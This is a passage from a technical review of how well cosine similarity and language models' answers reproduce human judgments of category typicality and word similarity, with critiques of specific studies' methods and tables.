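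Unlike cosine, recos also depends on the direction of the axes, which is a theoretical weakness. For the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2), cosine and recos are both 0.8. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees and stretching them equally gives (1, 3) and (−1, 3). The cosine is still 0.8, but the recos is now 1. If a model was trained on cosine, rotating all its output vectors like this would not change its training loss, so the order of their entries may be partly accidental. Ai acknowledges that it is unclear what a shared order of dimensions means when the dimensions have no clear meaning, and presents recos as a complement to cosine.

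Recos is symmetric, like cosine, so it can't reproduce Tversky's asymmetry, and neither formula accounts for context. *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* addresses both problems by measuring how similar two texts are after setting aside what they share with a third. The result can change when the texts switch roles. This comes closer to meeting Goodman's demand to state the respect in which things are similar, since the third text defines what to leave out. But the researcher has to choose that text, and "birds" and "reptiles" could get one score with "animals" set aside and another with "pets".

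## Category names and their typical members

A single vector for "birds" represents both robins and penguins, although people consider robins better examples of birds. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed in the 1970s that people see some members of a category as better examples than others, a quality psychologists call typicality. In Rosch's theory, as *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning* (2021) summarizes it, the most typical member of a category shares the most features with the other members and the fewest with members of other categories. A robin flies and perches in trees, as many birds do, while a penguin does neither and swims like a seal.

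Typicality is a harder test of a model's vectors than category boundaries. Every bird's vector could be closer to those of other birds than to that of any tool, even if "penguin" were as close to "bird" as "robin" is.

### Sorting words into categories

Shani, LeCun and colleagues (2025, since revised) ran both tests on more than 40 models in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. The models range from BERT and GPT-2 to versions of Llama and Qwen with about 70 billion parameters. They combined three classic sets of human ratings, with 48, 552 and 449 items, into one set of 1,049 items in 34 categories. For each word, they used the token embedding as a static vector and the word's hidden states in the sentence "This is a {word}." as contextual vectors. If a model splits a word into several tokens, they averaged the tokens' vectors.

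Shani and colleagues tested the category boundaries by sorting the items with k-means, using as many clusters as there were human categories. The algorithm starts with that number of random centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps. Standard k-means uses straight-line distance, so this half of the study is not strictly a test of cosine similarity.

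They then scored the clusters by adjusted mutual information (AMI):

$$\mathrm{AMI}=\frac{I-E[I]}{\bar H-E[I]}$$

Here *I* is the information that an item's cluster gives about its human category, *E*[*I*] is the average of *I* over random clusterings with clusters of the same sizes, and *H̄* is the value that *I* would have if the clusters and categories matched perfectly. For example, an algorithm can sort "robin", "sparrow", "chair" and "table" into two pairs in three ways. One way separates birds from furniture and gives one bit of information, and the other two give none, so the average is 1/3 of a bit. The correct sorting therefore has an AMI of (1 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 1, and each of the others has (0 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = −0.5, so random guessing averages zero.

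AMI differs from the percentage of items in the right cluster. For ten large categories of equal size, an AMI of about 0.45 would mean that 70% of the items were in the right cluster, if the rest were scattered evenly over the other nine. An AMI of 0.55 would mean about 77%, and 0.60 about 80%.

Shani and colleagues report an average AMI of about 0.45 for static vectors and 0.55 for the best layer of each model. BERT-large reached 0.60 with only 340 million parameters. The much older static vectors of word2vec and GloVe did about as well as the best layers of recent models. So the vectors of many kinds of model separate broad categories fairly well, and making a model larger doesn't reliably improve the separation.

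However, the detailed table of static scores in the paper's appendix doesn't match the average of 0.45. No model in it scores above 0.29 on any of the three datasets, and Llama 3.1 70B scores 0.03, 0.02 and 0.004. The table also lists negative values for normalized mutual information, a related measure that can't be negative. The table may be left over from an earlier analysis, or its values may be what remained after subtracting a baseline. If the table is right, the static vectors of the largest models barely separate the categories, so it would be unsurprising if they also missed typicality.

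### Is a robin closer to "bird" than a penguin is?

For typicality, Shani and colleagues took the cosine between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird". They then computed the Spearman correlation with human typicality ratings, which compares how two measures rank the items and ignores the sizes of the gaps. Most of the correlations were below 0.2. These are some of the results for the two larger datasets, with static vectors and with hidden states from the layer that had the best AMI:

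| Model | 552 items, static | 552 items, best layer | 449 items, static | 449 items, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | .275 | .148 | .250 | .026 |
| T5-large | .259 | .226 | .178 | .282 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .108 | .130 | .081 | .087 |
| Llama 3 70B | .161 | .023 | .155 | .050 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | .105 | .079 | .084 | −.060 |
| word2vec | .349 | – | .437 | – |

The correlations that Shani and colleagues plot come from the static vectors, which are a poor measure of what a large model has learned about birds because the model has not yet done any processing. Tokenization makes this worse. The items average 2.19 tokens each in Llama and Qwen, compared with 1.65 in BERT. If a model splits "penguin" into "pen" and "guin", the average of the two token embeddings has little to do with penguins, and the model can only combine the tokens into a representation of the word in later layers.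 This may partly explain why word2vec, which has a vector for each whole word, does better than much larger modern models.

The contextual vectors were an important addition, but they generally didn't strengthen the correlations. Thirty models have results for both static and contextual vectors on all three datasets, which makes 90 comparisons. The correlation was lower at the best layer than for the static vectors in 54 of them and higher in 33. So the weak correlations are not just a result of taking vectors from too early in the network. But Shani and colleagues chose each layer because it separated the categories best, and a different layer might rank members within a category better.

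Combining categories may also lower the correlations. Each dataset has one correlation, apparently computed over all of its items at once. (The tables mark 0.084 as statistically significant but not 0.082, which fits the threshold of about 0.083 for 552 items.) Suppose "robin", "hawk" and "penguin" have cosines of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 with "bird", while "chair", "lamp" and "rug" have cosines of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 with "furniture". Suppose also that people give the items in each category typicality ratings of 3, 2 and 1, in that order. The correlation is 1 within each category but only 0.48 over all six items, because every piece of furniture has a lower cosine than every bird.

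*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) avoided this problem by computing a separate correlation for each category, and still found that cosines matched human judgments of typicality poorly. Its main results are for a very small model, Gemma 3 270M, but it reports broadly similar trends in models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Bolik and colleagues also replaced cosine with a measure based on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state down into a few active features out of many thousands. Researchers can often give an individual feature a meaning. The new measure scored the similarity of two words by the share of active features they had in common. Its correlations with human typicality were near zero for most categories, although it might have been expected to pick up shared properties such as flying. The feature overlaps agreed better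 with the cosines than with the human data.

The captions of Shani and colleagues' typicality tables seem to conflict with the paper's text in two ways. In the captions, the cosine is between an item and the centre of its cluster, but in the text it is between an item and the category's name. According to the captions, higher human scores also mean *less* typical items, so a positive correlation would indicate disagreement. Shani and colleagues interpret positive correlations as agreement, so they probably reversed the scores before the analysis. Most of the correlations are weak either way, but the conflicting descriptions of the cosine leave it unclear what they measure.

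### From weak correlations to how models organise concepts

Shani and colleagues conclude that language models form broad categories but struggle with the finer distinctions that matter to people. Their results show that the cosine similarity between a member and its category name is a poor guide to typicality. The model may still have information about typicality, because it could store it in some way other than closeness to the category name's vector.

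*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used a different method and found a good deal of fine structure within categories. The paper tested how well vectors from a language model predict human ratings of a category's members on a particular feature. The prompt indicated the relevant feature by first showing the model the two members with the most extreme values. With those two members excluded, the correlation with human ratings was above .5 for 47 of 52 combinations of category and feature. These ratings did not measure typicality, but vectors that contained only broad categories could not have produced this result.

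Shani and colleagues make a further claim, that models favour "aggressive statistical compression" while people keep more nuance. They score a grouping of items by adding two quantities:

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{complexity}+\beta\cdot\text{distortion}$$

Complexity is the number of bits needed to specify an item's cluster. Distortion is the average squared distance between each item's vector and the centre of its cluster, and *β* is set to 1. A lower total counts as more efficient, and the clusters from the models' vectors had lower totals than the human categories.

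But k-means works by reducing this distortion. For a given number of clusters, a successful run finds the grouping with the least distortion. Its clusters would have less distortion than the human categories even if the vectors were random. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that people and models organise concepts according to different priorities.

Models' answers better show whether they treat some members of a category as more typical. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) tested early models on simple statements about category membership and on inferences about categories, and found that typicality had a modest positive effect on both. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) varied the item in a prompt and measured the probability the model assigned to the category word. In nearly all categories, the probability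 was significantly higher for more typical items.

More recent models strongly favour certain members. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name a member of a category and compared their answers with the first answers that people gave. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers for trees but 31% of people's. For fruit, 14% of people said "orange", compared with 3 of 828 model responses. In the 14 categories with complete human data, the most popular answer was the first choice of 75% of models, compared with 34% of people.

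The census shows that models' behaviour can be very uneven within a category such as trees, but the evidence that this unevenness is human-like comes mainly from the older studies. In the census, the models shared people's top answer in only 5 of the 14 categories. They were also asked for a single example rather than typicality ratings, and a favourite answer doesn't show how a model would rank the other members.

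### Wings and passengers

Category names also appear in research on properties. Hu and colleagues distinguish principled properties, such as airplanes having wings, from statistical ones, such as airplanes having passengers. Some psychologists think people can't learn this distinction from statistics alone.

Hu and colleagues first had 84 people rate statements from a set of 208 on a scale from −3 (completely false) to 3 (completely true). "Airplanes have wings" averaged 2.9, and the rating dropped only to 2.6 when the statement began "Because they are airplanes". "Airplanes have passengers" averaged 1.8 but dropped to 0.6 with the same addition.

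Principled properties also tend to be more common, so a model that only tracks how often things have a property could appear to distinguish the two kinds. Hu and colleagues therefore collected ratings of prevalence, such as how likely airplanes are to have seatbelts, and found that people's truth ratings still separated the two kinds of property at equal prevalence.

Hu and colleagues computed cosines in six models, including BERT and GPT-2. In all six, the cosines were higher for principled properties than for statistical ones, but this difference almost disappeared after controlling for prevalence. GPT-3.5's direct ratings still separated the two kinds of property, but only barely (*t* = 2.05, where about 2 is the usual threshold for significance), while GPT-4's ratings separated them clearly (*t* = 5.18). Anisotropy probably doesn't explain the cosines' poor results, because Hu and colleagues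 removed the seven directions with the most variance before computing them.

This comparison changed both the model and the method, and the two methods tested different things. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated sentences that began "Because they are airplanes", while the cosine compared "airplanes" with "have passengers". That cosine is the same whether the question is about airplanes in general or about what makes them airplanes, so it could not reproduce the drop from 1.8 to 0.6 even if the model distinguished the two perfectly. A fairer test would ask one open chat model for the ratings and compute cosines from its hidden states for the same statements. If the ratings separated the two kinds of property and the cosines did not, the failure would be due to the method rather than the model.

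### Categories that experts defined

In *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, Zhu, Duan and Li (2026) report a comparison that keeps the method fixed and changes only the training. They used two of Alibaba's text-embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding 0.6B and 4B, and posts from 28 Reddit forums. Seventeen forums covered mental health topics, such as anxiety and depression, and 11 covered other subjects, such as fitness and jokes. They represented each forum by the average vector of its posts and compared the forums by cosine similarity.

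The expert standard was a table marking which of 14 symptoms, such as worry and sleep disturbance, characterize each forum's topic. Two annotators, one with a background in clinical psychology, filled in the table separately and agreed on 94% of the entries. The distance between two forums is the share of their combined symptoms that only one of them has. For example, the anxiety and health anxiety forums have five symptoms each and share four. Of their six combined symptoms, two belong to only one forum, so their distance is 2/6, or 0.33.

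Zhu and colleagues used RSA to compare the two tables of distances, both before and after training the models to recognize which forum a post came from. The correlations were as follows:

| Forums compared | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 on mental health | 0.6B | .541 | .712 |
| 17 on mental health | 4B | .628 | .763 |
| All 28 | 0.6B | .703 | .758 |
| All 28 | 4B | .735 | .789 |

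The correlations for all 28 forums are higher, partly because the 11 other forums have no symptoms in the expert table, so a model can score well just by separating them from the 17 mental-health forums. The results for the 17 are more informative because they depend on finer distinctions, like comparing geckos with toads instead of animals with tools.

Training brought the cosines closer to the symptom table, even though it never included the table. Learning to tell the forums apart may have made the models rely less on features that unrelated forums share, such as a chatty style. Much of the agreement could still come from topics that the forums have in common. When Zhu and colleagues controlled for the mix of topics in each forum, the correlation across all 28 forums fell to between .42 and .49. That is still substantial, and the control may remove some of the structure that the experts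 had in mind, because symptoms are themselves a topic people write about.

The most useful result for evaluating the proxy is that the same model family, posts and formula gave a correlation of .541 or .712, depending on whether the model had one extra round of training. The results don't apply directly to category names, because Zhu and colleagues averaged over large numbers of posts, and the vector for the single word "anxiety" might be related to the vector for "depression" quite differently.

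### What a bare name leaves open

When a researcher embeds only a name, there is no context to show which sense of the word is meant. Shani and colleagues counted the dictionary senses of 943 words in their data and found a median of 2 and a mean of 3.47, with 52 for "running". They argue that ambiguity is unlikely to explain their results because most of the words have only one or two senses. But a word with two senses is still ambiguous, and the effect on the results could go either way. One of Rosch's datasets includes "bat" as an atypical bird. If the sports equipment sense moves the vector for "bat" away from "bird", the low cosine will seem to match human ratings, but for a reason unrelated to typicality. "Orange" is a typical fruit, and if the colour sense moves its vector away from "fruit", the cosine will seem to conflict with human ratings. An ambiguous category name is a bigger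 problem because it affects the cosine of every item in the category.

Adding words can settle a word's sense, but may also change its representation in other ways. Bolik and colleagues put adjectives before nouns, as in "yellow shovel", and checked which of the noun's sparse-autoencoder features stayed active. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so they expected the features for "shovel" to remain and some for "yellow" to be added. Instead, typically between 20% and 60% of the noun's original features disappeared, and more disappeared as they added adjectives. *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* (2023) starts from sentences that already contain the category word. It replaces that word with a member, such as "birds" with "robins", and measures typicality by the probability BERT assigns to the new word or by how little the sentence's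 vector changes. Each sentence helps to fix the sense of the category word, and both versions share the rest of the text.

Shani and colleagues compare items with singular category names like "bird", while Hu and colleagues use plurals like "airplanes". Neither study tests whether the choice affects the results. A plural suggests the class more clearly than a singular does, but "birds" and "reptiles" might also get a higher cosine partly because both are plural. Singular names can produce unnatural sentences, such as "This is a furniture". Running the analysis with both forms takes little extra work, and if the ranking of the pairs changes, it is not robust enough to support a claim about concepts.

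Even when the word's sense and grammatical number are fixed, the vector for "bird" could reflect how people use the label, what they say about birds as a class, or what individual birds have in common. These can differ a lot. For example, "scientist" appears in job advertisements and survey results, while "Marie Curie" appears in texts about radium and Nobel prizes.

Gupta, Boleda and Padó (2018), in *Instantiation*, compared 577 category names with 4,750 individual members, including people, cities and rivers, using word2vec vectors trained on news. Members of the same category had an average cosine of 0.22 with each other and 0.16 with the category's name. So a name like "Marie Curie" was typically closer to one like "Einstein" than to "scientist". Members of different categories had an average cosine of only 0.05, about the same as the 0.04 between members and the names of other categories,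 so the higher similarity between members of the same category isn't just because names of individuals resemble one another in general.

An alternative is to represent a category by the average vector of its members. In the same data, the average had a cosine of 0.55 with the members and 0.29 with the category's name, both much higher than the name's own cosine of 0.16 with the members. Gupta and colleagues take the 0.29 as a sign that averages represent categories well. But averaging raises cosines automatically. Suppose a category has *n* members with vectors of length 1, any two members have a cosine of *c*, and the name has a cosine of *s* with each. Then

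$$\cos(\text{member},\text{average})=m,\qquad \cos(\text{name},\text{average})=\frac{s}{m},\qquad m=\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}}$$

With *c* = 0.22, *s* = 0.16 and ten members (close to the average in this dataset), *m* is 0.55 and *s*/*m* is 0.29. Gupta and colleagues observed these same values, but both follow from the cosines of 0.22 and 0.16, so they are not further evidence. The 0.55 is also higher because each member is included in the average it is compared with. Comparing a member with the average of the other nine would give about 0.40.

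Their classification experiments are better evidence for representing a category by the average of its members' vectors. They trained networks to classify whether a member belonged to a category, using wrong answers of the same general type, such as "astronomer" for George Washington. With vectors for the category names, the best network scored 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely better than the 0.67 from answering yes every time. The task was easier with averages of members. The experiments used named individuals and word2vec vectors, so the advantage may not be the same for robins and penguins in a modern embedding model.

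Averages also work well with vectors from a generative model. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* sorted everyday objects into categories using either prototypes, which summarize each category in a single vector, or individual examples. Prototypes gave the right category for about 91% of objects in one set and 92% in another, compared with 87% and 89% for individual examples. The comparison doesn't include the vectors for the category names, so it shows that a summary of the members works but not how much better it works than the name.

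The average embedding of a category's members depends on which members are included and how they are weighted. If a list of birds contains only robins, sparrows and finches, the average will be close to typical birds, and "penguin" will seem atypical partly because of how the list was chosen. Weighting every species equally would give a different average from weighting each by how often people mention it. To compare birds with reptiles, a researcher could compute the cosine between the two names and the cosine between the two averages, then rank each against the same measure for other pairs of categories. If birds and reptiles rank high by their averages but not by their names, the members are similar in ways that the use of the labels doesn't reflect, and the researcher would need to define "the similarity of birds and reptiles" more precisely before attributing it to a model.

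## Asking a model and reading its hidden states

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* recommends giving a chat model the similarity tasks that psychologists give people, as a way to infer its representations. Each task produces a separate measure of the model's behavioural similarity, so it makes sense to check whether the model's answers agree across tasks before comparing them with cosines.

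### Three tasks for GPT-3

Suresh and colleagues gave GPT-3 the same three tasks that people had done with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. For the feature lists, they asked the model five times to list the features of each concept, which produced 580 different features. They then asked it whether each concept had each feature, such as whether alligators are ectothermic. This raised the number of combinations marked as true from 786 to 7,845, out of 17,400. For the triplets, they asked GPT-3 the same questions as the human participants. For the ratings, they asked it to rate each of the 435 pairs of concepts with a single number from 1 to 7.

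Each task gives a map with one point per concept. To compare two maps, Suresh and colleagues used the squared Procrustes correlation. Procrustes analysis shifts, rotates, reflects and resizes one map to fit it onto another as closely as possible. If *a* and *b* are the positions of a concept in the two maps, and both maps have their centre at zero, then

$$R^2=1-\frac{\min_{s,Q}\sum_i\|a_i-s\,Q\,b_i\|^2}{\sum_i\|a_i\|^2}$$

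where *Q* is a rotation or reflection and *s* is a change of size. The result is 1 if the maps have the same shape, and it is usually read as the share of variation that they have in common. The human maps shared 96%, 84% and 72% by this measure.

A single large division between concepts can produce a high *R*² between two maps. Suppose one map has "gecko" at (−3, 1), "toad" at (−3, −1), "hammer" at (3, 1) and "saw" at (3, −1), and a second map is the same except that "hammer" and "saw" have swapped places. The vertical positions in the two maps are unrelated, so the maps share only the separation between animals and tools. In each map, the squared distances from the centre add up to 40. The best fit leaves 7.6 of this unexplained, so *R*² is 1 − 7.6/40, or 0.81.

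The triplets also depend heavily on this division. In 52% of the possible triplets from these 30 concepts, exactly one option belongs to the same category as the target. In another 26%, neither option does, as when the question is whether an anvil is more like a caiman or a tortoise. Only the remaining 22% have all three concepts in the same category. If people always chose the option in the target's category when there was exactly one, and otherwise chose at random, a map that captured only the division would predict about 76% of their choices. The actual human map predicted 75% of the choices held back for testing, and GPT-3's map predicted 78% of GPT-3's.

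These are the shares of variation that GPT-3's maps had in common with the human ones:

| GPT-3's task | Human feature lists | Human triplets | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Triplets | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3's feature lists and triplets matched the human maps about as well as the human maps matched one another. Its feature lists had more in common with human ratings than human feature lists did (89% against 84%). The paper's conclusion includes the triplets among the tasks on which GPT-3 matched people poorly, but the figures in its results section contradict this.

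Suresh and colleagues conclude that GPT-3's conceptual structure depends on the task, whereas people's is stable. The evidence that GPT-3's structure varies comes mostly from its ratings, which shared less than half of their variation with either its feature lists or its triplets. The feature lists and triplets shared 72% with each other, which equals the lowest figure between any two human tasks.

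GPT-3's ratings might have done so badly simply because there were too few of them to average out odd answers. Its feature map rests on 17,400 yes-or-no answers and its triplet map on 3,600 choices, but its rating map apparently rests on only 435 numbers. One odd rating directly changes the distance between two concepts, while one odd answer about a feature hardly moves a concept. The human map averages out odd ratings because ten people rated every pair, and their ratings were very consistent, with a reliability of .98. GPT-3 was in effect a single participant, and a single person's ratings might also agree less well with that person's own triplets.

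The vectors that Suresh and colleagues took from GPT-3 matched the human maps less closely than the model's feature lists did, but still shared 66% of their variation with those lists. The paper describes the vectors as GPT-3's hidden activations but does not explain how they were obtained. OpenAI sold access to embeddings but not to GPT-3's hidden states, so the vectors may have come from a separate embedding model. If so, even this early attempt to compare a model's answers with its hidden states would have used text embeddings as a proxy.

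GPT-3 is several generations old, and the evidence on whether newer models are more coherent is indirect. In De Deyne's results, GPT-4's ratings predicted people's choices among three words with correlations of .77 to .84, which suggests that the rating task can work well. But the task still matters in more recent models. Schiekiera and colleagues found that forced choices match hidden states substantially better than free associations do in eight of them. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025), which shares some researchers with the GPT-3 study, still cites that study as evidence that language models vary with the task. This is a reasonable description of GPT-3 but weak evidence about models from 2026. In the original study, asking models to reason before answering brought their maps closer to the human ones but made only some models more coherent.

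### Stated choices and cosines in the same model

Open models allow a cleaner comparison, because anyone can read their hidden states and ask them questions. *Cat, Rat, Meow* reports such a comparison for 32 models from six families, including Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. Seventeen had only been pretrained to predict text, and the other 15 had then been instruction-tuned, or trained to follow instructions.

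The test used 2,539 triplets of words, each with at least 17 human judgments about which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. The researchers counted the majority's choice as the human answer. To get a choice from the hidden states, they entered each word separately, recorded the hidden state at its last token, mean-centred the vectors within each layer, and took the option with the higher cosine. They also put the question to the instruction-tuned models in words, with the options in random order. The table gives the share of triplets on which some of these models matched the human majority:

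| Model | Hidden states, best layer | Stated choice | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.80 | 0.44 | 4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.78 | 0.57 | 1% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.79 | 0.70 | 7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 0.48 | 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0% |
| OpenELM-3B | 0.77 | 0.00 | 100% |

The smallest Qwen model did slightly worse than guessing when it answered the question, although its hidden states contained enough information to match the majority on 80% of triplets. Invalid answers explain little of this gap. Hidden-state scores barely changed with model size, while the stated choices improved and caught up in the largest models. The cosine between a small model's hidden states can therefore predict human judgments well without predicting the model's own answers.

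The average person agreed with the majority on 82% of triplets, so Llama-3.1-8B did as well as a typical participant by either method. This is a good result, but a model could score higher, because the majority vote removes individual participants' quirks. A perfect predictor of the majority would score 1.

Equal scores also don't imply that the model's cosines predict its answers. Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states and stated choices each differed from the majority on 18% of triplets. The two methods would always agree with each other if these were the same triplets, agree on about 70% of triplets if the errors were independent, and agree on only 64% if the errors never overlapped. Testing whether cosines predict a model's choices therefore requires comparing the two on each triplet.

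The hidden-state scores also have an advantage, because the table gives each model's best layer. The researchers took vectors from three places in every layer, so a model with 24 layers would have had 72 chances to score well. They chose the best one using the same human judgments that determined its score. With 2,539 triplets, luck would probably add no more than about two percentage points. That can't explain the 36-point gap in the smallest Qwen model, but it could easily decide which method is ahead in Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing the layer on half the triplets and scoring it on the other half would remove this advantage. Someone without human judgments would also not know which layer to use.

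Hidden states do not always do better than answers. The paper's appendix reports results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to reason at length. Its hidden states matched the majority on at most 71% of triplets, while its answers, given after up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning, matched on 80%. The researchers suggest that such a model may not need to keep similarity in an easily readable form, because it can work out the answer step by step. Its base model had also trained heavily on mathematics, which might have lowered the hidden-state score. Either way, the cosine between its vectors for two bare words leaves out whatever the reasoning contributes.

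### Cats, rats and close calls

Most people said "cat" was closer in meaning to "meow" than to "rat", but in the hidden states of all 17 pretrained models it was closer to "rat". Likewise, people matched "dryer" with "lint", while in the hidden states it was closer to "dishwasher". The researchers selected these examples because every pretrained model differed from a clear human majority. They suggest that people sometimes judge by association, while the models' hidden states more often reflect category, but they caution that a handful of examples can't establish this.

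It is debatable whether "rat" is a mistake, because the question doesn't specify which relation counts. A rat and a cat are both small mammals, whereas a meow is a sound, so "rat" is a good answer if "close in meaning" means "similar in kind". The models' preference for "toothbrush" over "pier" as a match for "surfboard" is harder to defend. These choices were computed from cosines, so we can't infer from them how a chat model would answer.

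If cosines measured similarity well, a large difference between two of them should also indicate an easy choice, and a small difference a hard one. The researchers tested this by comparing how clearly people and models preferred one option. For people, they divided the winning margin by the total number of votes. A vote of 15 to 2 gives 13/17, or 0.76, and a vote of 9 to 8 gives 1/17, or 0.06. For models, they divided the smaller cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) by the larger and subtracted the result from 1. Cosines of 0.7 and 0.4 give distances of 0.3 and 0.6, so the score is 1 − 0.3/0.6, or 0.5.

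The correlation between the two measures was below 0.4 in every case, even in models whose choices usually matched the majority. The votes may account for some of the weakness, since 17 people give only a rough estimate of how divided a population is. Still, the low correlation is a reason to be careful with statements such as "birds are much closer to reptiles than to tools". Two cosines can be in the right order even when the gap between them is a poor guide to how strongly people prefer one option.

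### What training changes

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) used triplets to find out which features of a model go with human-like similarity. The researchers collected 35,000 answers from each of 77 open models, which ranged from 100 million to 42 billion parameters. The questions covered 128 objects, including lions, banjos and cars, from THINGS, a database of 1,854 object concepts. An algorithm turned each model's answers into a map with 30 dimensions. The researchers then used Procrustes analysis to measure how much of the variation in a human map each model's map explained.

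These maps measure behavioural similarity, although the paper's title refers to representations. Studdiford and colleagues used the models' answers rather than their hidden states because there is no general way to identify which part of a model holds its knowledge of meanings, which makes it hard to compare different model families fairly. Using answers avoids having to choose the best layer, but any difficulty a model has answering the question lowers its score.

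Instruction tuning mattered most. In a regression that included all the features at once, tuned models explained about 13 percentage points more of the variation in the human map than untuned ones. This is a large effect, since the best model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, explained only 49%. These were the features with a significant independent effect:

| Feature | Change in share of variation explained |
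|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | +0.13 |
| Wider feed-forward layers | +0.049 |
| Wider hidden states | +0.048 |
| Longer maximum context | +0.042 |
| More attention heads | −0.045 |
| Training on images as well as text | −0.102 |

The four middle rows presumably show the effects of a one-standard-deviation increase, so they aren't directly comparable with the effects of tuning and images. Model size correlated with human-like similarity at .45 but had no significant effect once the regression controlled for the other features. The paper's abstract also lists the size of the attention heads as a factor, but its effect was not significant in the regression.

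These are correlations among existing models, and some are unlikely to be direct causes. A question about a lion, a banjo and a car takes up one line, so a model doesn't need a 100,000-token context to answer it. Long contexts are more common in newer models with better training, which may explain the correlation. The negative effect of images is also uncertain because few of the models had trained on them. The effect of instruction tuning is more convincing because it appeared again, and was larger (0.235), when the researchers repeated the study with 213 words for emotions.

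A few developers have released versions of the same model from successive stages of training, which allows a more controlled comparison. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 explained 30% of the variation in the human map before tuning and 39% after training on example answers. This rose to 41% after training on people's preferences between answers, and stayed there after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The 7-billion-parameter version improved from 18% to 36% over the first two stages, but fell to 24% after the last. The row for the "base" version of Llama 3.1 8B may be mislabelled, because its score is identical to that of Tulu 3 8B, a tuned model, in the full ranking.

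Studdiford and colleagues conclude that tuning brings a model's representations closer to people's. It may instead mostly make the model better at answering. Several of their models also appear in the *Cat, Rat, Meow* study, which makes it possible to put scores from hidden states next to scores from answers. For these three, both studies tested versions from before and after tuning:

| Model | Hidden states, before tuning | Hidden states, after | Answers, before tuning | Answers, after |
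|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The hidden-state columns give the share of triplets that match the human majority, while the answer columns give the share of variation in the human map that the answers account for, so only changes can be usefully compared across them. The two Gemma models' hidden states were nearly as human-like before tuning as after it, but their answer scores more than doubled. These models seem to have already had the information and learned to express it. Qwen's hidden states improved too, so tuning may have rearranged them. But *Cat, Rat, Meow* entered words on their own for pretrained models and inside a chat template for tuned ones, which may account for part of the improvement.

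Other results also suggest that the scores partly reflect skill at answering. Models that scored higher on a standard test of following instructions tended to agree more with the human map (a correlation of .68). OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b explained just 9% of the variation, slightly less than a Gemma model with 270 million parameters. A model of that size probably knows more about lions and banjos than this result suggests, so the prompt probably didn't suit it. GPT-J-6B came last with 2.5%. The earlier study of trust concepts compared this model's hidden states, and their cosines evidently could not have stood in for its answers to questions like these.

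However, GPT-5.4 should have had no trouble with the instructions, and Studdiford and colleagues had included it as a likely upper limit. Several open models with much lower scores on general tests matched people better. FastText, a table of word vectors that cannot answer questions, also did notably well. More capable models evidently do not always have more human-like similarity.

Some of the remaining difference arises because the human participants saw photographs, while the models read words. A photograph shows which kind of bow or mouse is meant, but the word alone doesn't, and the models matched people less well on words with several meanings. McKnight and Fyshe (2024), in *Characterizing Human and Zero-Shot GPT-3.5 Object-Similarity Judgments*, found a related problem when they gave GPT-3.5 an odd-one-out task with the same database. The similarities from its answers correlated with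 human ones at 0.42, and colour was among the properties they captured least well.

### No single structure, or a poor question

When a model's answers disagree with its hidden states, or with its own answers on another task, the model may have no single similarity structure. Suresh and colleagues favour this explanation. They argue that people have a common core of concepts that supports many tasks, whereas a language model builds each word's vector from its context, so a different prompt may produce a different arrangement of concepts. Alternatively, the model may have a fairly stable structure that the question or answer format fails to reveal.

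For small and early models, the evidence mostly favours the second explanation. The OpenELM models almost never answered in the required format, so their scores of zero are not evidence of how they relate words. When *Cat, Rat, Meow* used the short question that people had received, most of the other models also scored around zero because they didn't reply with just one of the two words. Adding "Answer with exactly one word" fixed this for most of them. In the GPT-3 study, one of Google's FLAN models answered "Dangerous" when asked whether a caiman or a crocodile was more similar to a shovel.

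The order in which words are listed can also distort correctly formatted answers. GPT-3.5's choices depended so strongly on order that McKnight and Fyshe asked about all six orders of each triplet and took the most common answer. In the word triplets with human judgments, the option listed first was the human choice 70% of the time. A model that always named the first option would therefore match people on 70% of triplets in the original order and 30% in the reverse order. Randomizing the order would bring its agreement to 50%, but its answers would still contain no information about meaning.

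Better prompts can't remove every mismatch, because a model's hidden states give different similarities at different layers. In Gemma 2 2B, agreement with people's similarity judgments rises, falls and rises again from layer to layer, while in OpenELM-1.1B it rises fairly steadily through the first two thirds of the model. The test presents words without surrounding context, so their relative positions change through processing alone. Different tasks could draw on different layers, and they can also call for different relations, as "cat" and "meow" illustrate. People's judgments also vary with the question and context, so some variation between tasks is compatible with a stable store of knowledge.

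Measuring how consistent each task is with itself would help to separate the explanations. Suppose that a researcher asks a model for ratings twice, with different wording and word order, and correlates the two tables to get the reliability of the ratings. The same can be done for triplets. A standard formula from psychology then estimates how well the tasks would correlate without random error:

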